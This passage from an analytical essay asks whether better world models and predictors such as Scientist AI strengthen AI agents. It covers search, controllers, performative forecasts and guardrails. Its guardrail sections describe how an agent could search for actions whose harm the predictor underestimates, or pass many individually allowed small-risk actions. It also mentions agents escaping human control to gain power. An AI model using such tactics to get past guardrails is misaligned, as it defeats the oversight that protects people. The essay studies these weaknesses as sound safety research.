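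A separate problem appears when a model trained on an expert's behaviour starts to choose its own actions. In an example from *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so a model trained on recordings correctly predicts that a prize follows whichever box the expert opens. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random, treats the choice as if an expert had made it, and becomes certain of finding the prize, although its chance is only one in two. The paper calls this a self-delusion and distinguishes it from confounding in recorded data. The problem also undermines the popular idea of asking such a model which actions would come before a success, because the request itself gives the model false evidence about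 its situation.

The delusion disappears if the model's inputs include the prize's location. Otherwise, the model has to treat its own actions as interventions and learn only from what follows them. It then updates its estimate of where the prize is based on what the opened box contains, not on the decision to open it. Engineers can train a model to do this, but they have to know which variables influence which.

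Robots and game-playing agents can act in their environments and run their own experiments, so these faults are usually temporary for them. The faults are harder to remove where experiments are dangerous or slow. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) cautions that designers of world models typically leave causal dependencies out of the model itself. For example, a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an engineer needs to know how much more dangerous a particular car becomes as visibility falls.

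### Weak search and unreliable controllers

Even the first chess programs could predict the position after any move without error, because the rules of chess determine it. They still played badly. Later programs used the same rules and became superhuman by searching further and evaluating positions better.

The rules of chess already give exactly what a move does to the board, so a program can't gain from a more accurate model of that step. But evaluating a position can be seen as predicting who will win, a prediction MuZero's model includes, and on that view chess programs did gain from predicting distant outcomes better. The rules also don't predict the opponent's reply. Most programs assume a strong reply, and a model of a particular opponent's weaknesses could still help them win some games faster.

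With learned models, too, changing the search can change the results while the model stays the same. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* compares a single search over 9,000 candidate action sequences with repeated smaller searches that covered 1,920 in total. On an object-pushing task, the single large search succeeded in 67 percent of episodes and the repeated searches in 36 percent. In a maze, the repeated searches did better, succeeding in 90 percent of episodes compared with 77 percent for the single search. After a wide search, the model's final choice among the remaining candidates made little difference, so a model that improved only this choice would have added little. When a gain in accuracy doesn't help because the search is weak, it may still help once the search improves.

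Even a good plan can fail if the agent doesn't carry it out as modelled. A self-driving car's planner chooses a trajectory, and a separate controller turns it into steering and acceleration. In *Plans Are Not Executions*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) connected a trained planner, which predicts the outcomes of 256 trajectories, to ten controllers it had not encountered in training. Some reacted late to steering commands, for instance, and others accelerated harder. The obvious remedy was to predict the path the car would actually follow and give the world model that path instead of the plan.

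The table shows the average driving score out of 100. A human driver scores 94.8. The hard scenes are those where the original planner scored below 80.

| | All scenes | Hard scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 87.98 | 32.04 |
| Predicted path replaces the plan | 88.02 | 36.53 |
| Imagined future adjusted, no information about the controller | 88.07 | 35.21 |
| Imagined future adjusted for the controller | 88.59 | 46.13 |

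More accurate paths added only 0.05 points. In a separate test, even the exact paths from the simulator barely improved the ranking of trajectories in difficult scenes. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the world model's training. It had learned to predict the motion resulting from a plan, so when it received the motion itself, it treated that motion as another plan. Keeping the plan as input and adjusting the imagined future worked much better.

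The way the hard scenes were chosen exaggerates the gains on them. They are the scenes where the original planner scored low, so almost any change in its choices would tend to raise the average. An adjustment with no information about the controller gained 3.2 points there, which is most of the 4.5 points gained by predicting the path. The full method gained 14.1 points, which is too much for this effect to explain.

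Better knowledge of how the car moves was therefore nearly useless to this planner only because of how the planner received it. Some limits on execution are harder to remove. If a robot's gripper lands anywhere within two centimetres of its target, a model accurate to a millimetre can't make the gripper more precise, though the model can help the robot choose plans that tolerate the error.

### Accuracy that takes too long

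A more accurate model is often slower, so a planner with a fixed time limit can compare fewer plans. How much this matters depends on how much accuracy the planner gains relative to the number of plans it gives up. Suppose the true values of possible plans are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model's estimate of each value has an independent, normally distributed error, and the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate.

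| Standard deviation of the model's error | Plans it can evaluate in time | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 2.90 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 2.24 |
| 0 | 10 | 1.54 |

Halving a model's error helps the planner a lot if the model stays as fast as before. If the model also becomes ten times slower, the planner does slightly worse than before, and with a perfect model that is a hundred times slower, it does much worse.

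*V-JEPA 2 (2025)* compares two models that differ greatly in speed when used to plan a robot arm's actions. Cosmos, which generates video of what the actions would lead to, took four minutes to choose a single action. At that rate, picking up an object and placing it elsewhere would take over an hour. V-JEPA 2-AC, which predicts a compressed representation of the next image, evaluated ten times as many candidate actions in 16 seconds, making it about 150 times faster per candidate. It also did better on every skill tested. But the comparison doesn't establish that Cosmos was more accurate, so it isn't evidence that a faster model can outperform a more accurate one.

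Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-JEPA*, measured the effect of slow planning by giving agents deadlines that counted both planning and movement time. The table gives average success over four simulated tasks. The planning times come from the test without deadlines.

| Planner | Time per plan | Success, no deadline | Success, with deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-JEPA | 11 ms | 96.5% | 87.7% |
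| INTACT | 26 ms | 95.6% | 75.3% |
| INTACT Guarded A | 127 ms | 96.3% | 58.8% |
| GC-IDM | 142 ms | 96.3% | 12.4% |
| LeWorldModel | 730 ms | 82.4% | 12.3% |

INTACT Guarded A, a slower variant of INTACT, was slightly better than the original when time didn't matter but 17 points worse when it did. Time per plan doesn't fully explain the results, because GC-IDM was only a little slower than this variant and did far worse.

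In the same study, exact predictions did not raise the planner's success rate. Fast-JEPA predicts intermediate states while it builds a first plan, then searches for improvements. When Zhang and colleagues replaced these predictions with exact states from the simulator, the success rate was 95.8 percent, compared with 96.3 percent for the learned model. Planning with the simulator's states took 781 milliseconds, about 72 times as long as with the learned model.

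Losses like these are almost always temporary, because computers get faster. Many tasks also have no deadline, and an engineer can use a slow model to train a policy in advance, as Dreamer does. Some planners also search more than they need to. *How Much Planning Is Enough? (2026)* proposes a way to find a smaller search budget for an existing model. The method runs the full and reduced searches on the same episodes, then counts the episodes in which only the full search succeeds and those in which only the reduced search does.

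### Forecasts that everyone can see

The discussion so far assumes a single planner in a world that does not respond to its forecasts. When other people also see a forecast, greater accuracy can make all of them worse off.

Two farmers have different land. One gets a good harvest in wet years and the other in dry years, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. A good harvest is 100 sacks of grain and a bad one is 36. If the farmers agree in advance to share, each gets 68 sacks whatever the weather. But if a perfect forecast comes out before they agree, the farmer who is about to have a good year will refuse to share. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 sacks or 36. If a farmer's utility is the square root of the harvest, this gamble is worth the same as a certain 64 sacks, so the forecast makes each farmer worse off by the equivalent of four sacks.

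Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, made this argument for whole markets and concluded that cautious traders would pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading. The argument is consistent with Good's theorem about free information because the forecast here also changes which deals are on offer.

The forecast does no harm if it arrives after the farmers have signed their insurance contracts. Even if it arrives earlier, farmers who can still change what they plant may gain more from a larger harvest than they lose in insurance. *The Two Faces of Information*, a later working paper, sets out when the loss of insurance outweighs what people gain by preparing for the shock on their own.

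A more accurate model of a market can be worthless to the public and still make its owner's planning agent much more successful, by making other traders worse off. In an example of Hirshleifer's, all traders are alike and can trade but not produce. Telling everyone the future leaves expected utility at 9.54, while a single trader who learns it secretly can expect 10.21, or 10.88 with some speculation.

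Forecasts can also change the events they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses such cases with a simple model. To illustrate it with the bank, suppose that a group of borrowers would default 60 percent of the time if the bank treated them like everyone else, and that each percentage point by which the bank's forecast exceeds 50 adds 0.2 points to the true rate.

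| How the bank chooses its forecast | Forecast | Resulting default rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From data on borrowers it treated like everyone else | 60% | 62% | 0.2360 |
| By retraining until the forecast comes true | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| By minimising the Brier score on the outcomes it causes | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

The forecast with the best score is wrong by more than three points. It scores well because it pushes more borrowers into default, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Such an improvement does not reflect better knowledge of the borrowers, and the additional defaults leave the bank worse off.

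Retraining a model until its forecasts come true does not guarantee that they are useful either. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity (2024)* warns that retraining can settle on forecasts that are far from the best available. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events (2025)* describes forecasts that exactly match the resulting frequencies but explain none of the variation in outcomes.

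In medicine, a forecast can come true because acting on it harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that reserves radiotherapy for the patients a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre withholds radiotherapy from them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and these patients would have benefited from it. Without it they die even sooner, and the model separates long from short survival better than before.

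A successful model can look worse by the same test. If doctors treat the patients a model identifies as likely to have a heart attack, and the treatment works, many of the predicted heart attacks never happen. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a hospital previously treated everyone or no one, a model whose forecasts are well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed outcomes. Earlier guarantees that calibrated forecasts do no harm don't apply here, because they assume that acting on a forecast doesn't change the event's probability.

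In these cases, accuracy becomes useful again if the planner treats its forecast as one of its actions and predicts its effects. The bank would then predict how many borrowers will default if it charges a given rate. This is an interventional question, like the one in the hospital example, and the bank could answer it by varying its rates at random.

### Details that no plan depends on

The robot with the wet floor gains nothing from predicting the wallpaper more accurately. Hirshleifer writes that "Information is of value only if it can affect action", and no fact about the wallpaper's pattern would change the robot's route.

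The wallpaper is irrelevant only to the robot's present task. If the owner tells the robot to photograph every place where the pattern is damaged, the same predictions become useful, as colour did in Wang and colleagues' grid. A detail can even become relevant without a new task. If the camera can't see the wet patch but damp has stained the wallpaper above it, a model that predicts stains well may also be better at predicting where the floor is slippery.

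Every feature matters to some possible task, since someone could always reward the agent for predicting that feature correctly. Researchers who hope to build strong predictors without strong agents therefore can't assume that a gain in accuracy will stay useless just because today's agents have no use for it. How soon it becomes useful depends partly on the kind of model. MuZero would need new training for a task involving the damaged wallpaper, because nothing in its training has required its model to keep such details. A model that predicts whole images may already have the details the new task requires, in which case its owner would only have to change the objective.

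## Can safety projects improve world models without strengthening agents?

Some safety researchers hope that strong predictors can provide much of the benefit of advanced AI without strong agents. This works only if nobody connects their predictor to a planner, or at least to a dangerous one, so the last premise of the argument for better agents must be false.

### A predictor without goals

Scientist AI is the most detailed of these proposals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) present it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to AI agents. They fear that agents could escape human control, because staying in operation and gaining power would help an agent achieve almost any goal. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act on the world. Scientist AI would have the intelligence but no goals, and it could act only by answering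 questions with probabilities.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the design a formal basis. A query consists of a context x and a statement y, and the ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior probability

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Dₙ is a fixed collection of n records. P₀ is the prior, the probability before seeing any records, and it might give more weight to simpler causal explanations. An exact answer would require a weighted average of the predictions from every possible explanation of the records. Nobody can compute that, so a neural network would learn to approximate it.

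Most of the records show only that somebody made a claim. One might record that the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. Whether the Earth does so is a separate, unobserved variable, and the predictor has to estimate its probability from all the evidence. An ordinary language model learns to continue a text as its writer would, so it may also learn to imitate people's goals and lies. Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid this by treating what people say as evidence to explain.

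They also rule out any training signal from the effects of the predictor's answers. If a developer released several versions and kept the one whose forecasts proved most accurate, this could favour forecasts that make the world more predictable, like the bank forecast that scored best by pushing more borrowers into default. Developers of Scientist AI would compare versions only on the fixed records. They could add later observations only to a new collection for a separate training run. The predictor could still forecast the effects of releasing an answer, because the design treats the release as an action.

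Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. In the 2026 paper, a predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even behind a safety filter, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. Bengio and colleagues group predictors by their training loss and let R be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. If training multiplies the share in each group by at most C, then

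probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a million and C is 50, for example, the probability is at most 1 in 20,000. The proof is short, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards causing harm, and R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor screens a chatbot's messages, and the harm occurs only if it misjudges 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1 percent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

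Bengio and colleagues present this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A single false belief about what harms people could cause all 10,000 errors at once. They also acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice.

### What a scaffold can add

Even if C and R are tiny, the theorem covers only harm from the predictor's own errors. A predictor with no goals of its own can still be an excellent component of someone else's agent, just as a chess program uses the rules of chess to win even though the rules have no goals. Bengio and colleagues argue only that their predictor would have no goals. They write that their guarantees "do not preclude" using it in an agentic system, and they leave misuse and the safety of such systems out of their analysis.

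In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The user writes a program, or *scaffold*, that repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and includes the result in the next query. Scientist AI keeps no memory between queries, but the scaffold can. The scaffold also supplies the goal and the means to act, the two ingredients of agency that Scientist AI's design removes or restricts. Scientist AI supplies the intelligence, which is probably the hardest part to build.

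Scientist AI would also be more useful to planners than many ordinary predictors are. It builds its forecasts from causal explanations, so users can ask it directly about the effects of actions, which the model in the hospital example could not forecast. When the records can't settle such a question, it should express its uncertainty instead of giving a confident wrong answer.

Bengio and colleagues recommend one use of Scientist AI that already involves planning. To help scientists, they would train a second network to propose experiments, favouring those likely to reveal the most about which theory is right. Scientist AI would predict the possible results, and people would carry out the experiments. This procedure chooses actions by their predicted consequences, with information as the objective, so replacing information with profit would produce a planner for making money.

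### Forecasting harm

Bengio and colleagues' main defence is a *guardrail*, a program that blocks an action if the predictor forecasts too much harm from it. The guardrail could check the actions of a separate AI agent or the predictor's own answers. The developer first specifies a harmful event H, such as an AI system copying itself to an outside server. For a proposed action a in circumstances c, the guardrail compares the probability of H with and without the action:

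Δ = logit P(H | c, do(a)) − logit P(H | c, do(nothing)).

Here logit p = log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The guardrail blocks the action if Δ reaches a threshold α.

Suppose an agent has to update a company's servers, the harm is losing customers' data, and α is 1. The predictor gives these forecasts:

| Action | Chance of data loss | Δ | Chance of finishing tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
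| Wait | 0.1% | 0 | 0% |
| Update one server at a time | 0.15% | 0.41 | 60% |
| Update all servers at once | 0.9% | 2.21 | 95% |

The guardrail blocks the third action, updating all the servers at once, so an agent with the goal of finishing tonight updates them one at a time. Without the guardrail, the same forecasts lead the agent to update them all at once. A saboteur would choose that action too, and would need only the forecasts of data loss. A general predictor accepts any outcome as y, not only the harm, so a user can pick another outcome and choose the action that makes it most likely.

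A developer could instead offer a guardrail that reveals much less, either by forecasting only harm or by reporting only whether it would block an action. But avoiding harms such as data loss is part of running servers well, so even forecasts of harm alone would make a server-managing agent more capable. An agent allowed to submit many variants of an action could also search for one whose harm the guardrail underestimates, which is a form of model exploitation.

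Small risks can also accumulate. If ten actions each add 0.4 to the log-odds of harm, the guardrail allows all of them, although together they multiply the odds by about 55. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment. They say that developers must check or assume that even an ideal predictor's guardrail would stay within that limit.

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose can work with an imperfect definition of harm because it only blocks actions. An agent that searched for the highest-scoring action would be much more likely to exploit any flaw in its objective. They concede that a definition of harm good enough to withstand that kind of optimisation would arguably solve the problem of aligning AI with human values.

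However, safety researchers need powerful predictors to guard powerful agents. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards, so that the system can't easily get around it. If a predictor is capable enough to guard the strongest agents, the builders of those agents would want to use it for planning. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would adapt existing language models to explain and estimate risks. That probably helps agent builders less, because they already have such models.

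### A world model for people to read

Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, proposes a world model that people could read as they would a large computer program. Ruthenis doubts that researchers will learn to align superintelligent agents in time, and hopes to find in a sufficiently powerful world model the knowledge that would get humanity out of this situation, such as how to enhance human intelligence or fully understand neural networks.

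The method is compression. A recording of a thousand falling stones takes less space if one stores the law of motion and each stone's starting point instead of every position. The shortest description of a large and varied dataset should likewise contain the regularities behind it. Ruthenis would measure length in a language that people can read, such as Python. A neural network would then count as very long, because its description would have to list all its weights. If compression needed unfamiliar concepts, the shortest description should introduce them through a chain of simple definitions that a reader could trace back to familiar ones.

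Ruthenis divides the problem into three parts. Ruthenis says the theory of learning a high-level concept from low-level data is well developed. Recognising the same concept in different data still lacks a formal theory, and work on automatically dividing data into suitable examples has hardly begun. Ruthenis optimistically expects the project to take three to five years.

Some commenters below the post doubted that the project would work at all. One pointed out that even short Python programs can be hard to understand. Another argued that a good world model requires an agent, because there are endless facts to learn, even about the wrinkles in a shirt, and only something with goals can decide which are worth learning. Ruthenis replied that people could choose the data and supply the goals themselves. If the second commenter is right, the project would have to build an agent to produce its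 world model.

Being easy to read would not make the model hard to plan with. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page of code, and Bengio and colleagues note that AlphaGo became superhuman by practising on games generated from them. A readable world model might even suit planners better than a neural network, because engineers could find the parts relevant to a task and leave out the rest. The agenda counts a model as safe only if it is not part of a superintelligent agent, but this condition applies to the model as its makers would deliver it and doesn't cover what other people might do with it.

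### Keeping the method secret

One commenter worried that the project would have to advance the methods by which AI systems learn to predict, and that somebody could then combine those advances with model-based reinforcement learning, which the commenter considered much more dangerous. Ruthenis agreed that sufficiently powerful compression algorithms are "obviously dual-use", meaning that they could serve both good and dangerous purposes, and said that researchers shouldn't publish them openly.

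The commenter then asked how Ruthenis would keep them out of agents. Developers had quickly used reinforcement learning to turn transformers, the networks behind today's language models, into agents, and the commenter expected any group with a finished simulator to do the same. Ruthenis proposed sharing sensitive details only with people who understand the danger, can keep quiet and could contribute, and noted that groups do keep commercial secrets. The commenter replied that people in AI are notoriously bad at this, and that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have made similar promises.

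Neither offered evidence about how often such secrets leak. Commercial secrecy is a precedent, but a company can profit from a secret that lasts only a few years, while a dangerous method may have to stay secret for as long as it remains dangerous. Outsiders may also discover the method independently, and news that a project has succeeded would encourage them to try.

Secrecy also makes it harder to find mistakes. A commenter who works on program induction, the automatic discovery of programs that explain data, couldn't see what advantage Ruthenis had over that field. Ruthenis began to answer, then decided it might be unwise to explain in public and promised a private reply. Ruthenis had also offered $5 to $100 for important flaws found in the plan, but outsiders can't check the parts that are kept private.

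Secrecy is much less of a safeguard for Scientist AI, because Bengio and colleagues have published its general design. However, they have not published a complete method for building it, and a developer could still keep the trained model private.

### Limiting what a planner can get

A project could also train its model on a single domain. Ruthenis suggests modelling only biology or physics if the aim is a medical technology. This restriction was originally meant to keep the model from simulating agents that might break out of the simulation, but it would also make the model useless for planning a political campaign. People could still use a biology model to plan in biology, including to design biological weapons, which is one of the misuses that Bengio and colleagues list. Another commenter warned that agents influence nearly all the observations people record, so a model trained without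 any trace of them might be very unreliable.

A compression algorithm that can discover the structure of biology from data could probably also discover the structure of markets, so the project would still need to keep the algorithm secret. Bengio and colleagues suggest instead training narrow models on the outputs of a general Scientist AI. But then the general model would already exist, and its owner would have to protect it.

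Developers can keep the model on their own computers and release only its answers. This stops users from changing the model and lets the developer refuse suspicious requests, but a planning agent can still use the model because it needs only the answers. Limiting the number of queries would slow the agent down. An agent that checks 50 actions at each of 200 steps needs 10,000 answers, which would take over three months at 100 a day. If it asks about only its five hardest decisions, it needs 250 answers and can finish in three days. Customers could also train their own model on the answers, and limits on customers don't restrict the developer's own use of the model.

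A more targeted restriction is to refuse questions about the effects of actions. Users of Scientist AI, like the hospital's planner, would then have only forecasts of what happens under present practice. The restriction does little in a domain without confounders, where such forecasts already give the effects of actions.

Refusing such questions would also make the predictor less useful for its intended purposes, because doctors want to know what a drug would do and a guardrail needs predictions of what an agent's action would do. A developer could allow these queries from its own guardrail and refuse them from customers. This would not protect Ruthenis's world model if people outside the project could read it, because they could change an action in the program and see what follows.

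### Models weaker than those already available

These restrictions would matter little if agent builders already had a better world model. A commenter on Ruthenis's post guessed that an interpretable model might lag several generations behind. If OpenAI's GPT-10 came with a world model that people understood as well as they understand their own, the commenter suggested, it would be about as useful as GPT-6. They called this a wild guess with huge uncertainty.

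If the guess is right, a company with an ordinary GPT-10 would gain little by replacing it with the interpretable model, because the company already had an equally useful model four generations earlier. The project could then release its model without making the best agents much stronger, though agent builders without access to the strongest models could still benefit.

The commenter, however, meant the gap as an objection, because Ruthenis wants a model powerful enough to change humanity's situation, and one that lags four generations behind may not be. Ruthenis doesn't expect the gap to grow. He argues that translating a world model into a readable language adds a fixed amount of computation, however large the model is. If he is right, the project is more likely to succeed but can't rely on the gap as a defence.

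A weaker model can still help an agent that already has a stronger one, as long as the two models get different things right, as the two frost forecasters did. The methods behind an interpretable model might also improve ordinary models, in which case agent builders would want the methods rather than the model itself.

### Whether the price is worth paying

Defenders of these projects can accept that a better predictor will help some agents but argue that the help will be small. Agent builders are improving their own models anyway, so a safety project should be judged by how much it adds to what they would have had without it. In several experiments, even a perfect model added little because something else limited the agent. In others, such as search with MuZero in Ms. Pac-Man, a perfect model added a great deal, so defenders can't assume that the gain will be small in general.

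Safety researchers can also argue that the benefits justify some gain in what agents can do. Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI as a guardrail partly because they expect companies to build powerful agents despite the danger. If companies will build those agents anyway, a guardrail that prevents a catastrophe could be worth making them slightly more capable. If Scientist AI can speed up research without agents, laboratories may also have less reason to build them. Bengio and colleagues do not expect technical measures to be enough, and also call for laws and international treaties.

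An agent built on Scientist AI might be safer than an equally capable agent trained with reinforcement learning, because its goal would be written in the scaffold, where people could inspect it. Reinforcement learning can give an agent goals that its developers never intended and cannot easily detect. The agent built on Scientist AI could still do harm if its user wrote a harmful goal, or a harmless-sounding one that the agent could achieve in a harmful way.

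Before releasing a new predictor, a safety project can measure part of how much the release would strengthen agents. Its researchers could give the same planners the new predictor and the best one that agent builders already have, and compare the results on a range of tasks. They should also test the two predictors together, since agent builders could combine them. A small difference would support the claim that the release adds little for now, but a future planner might make much better use of the new predictor.
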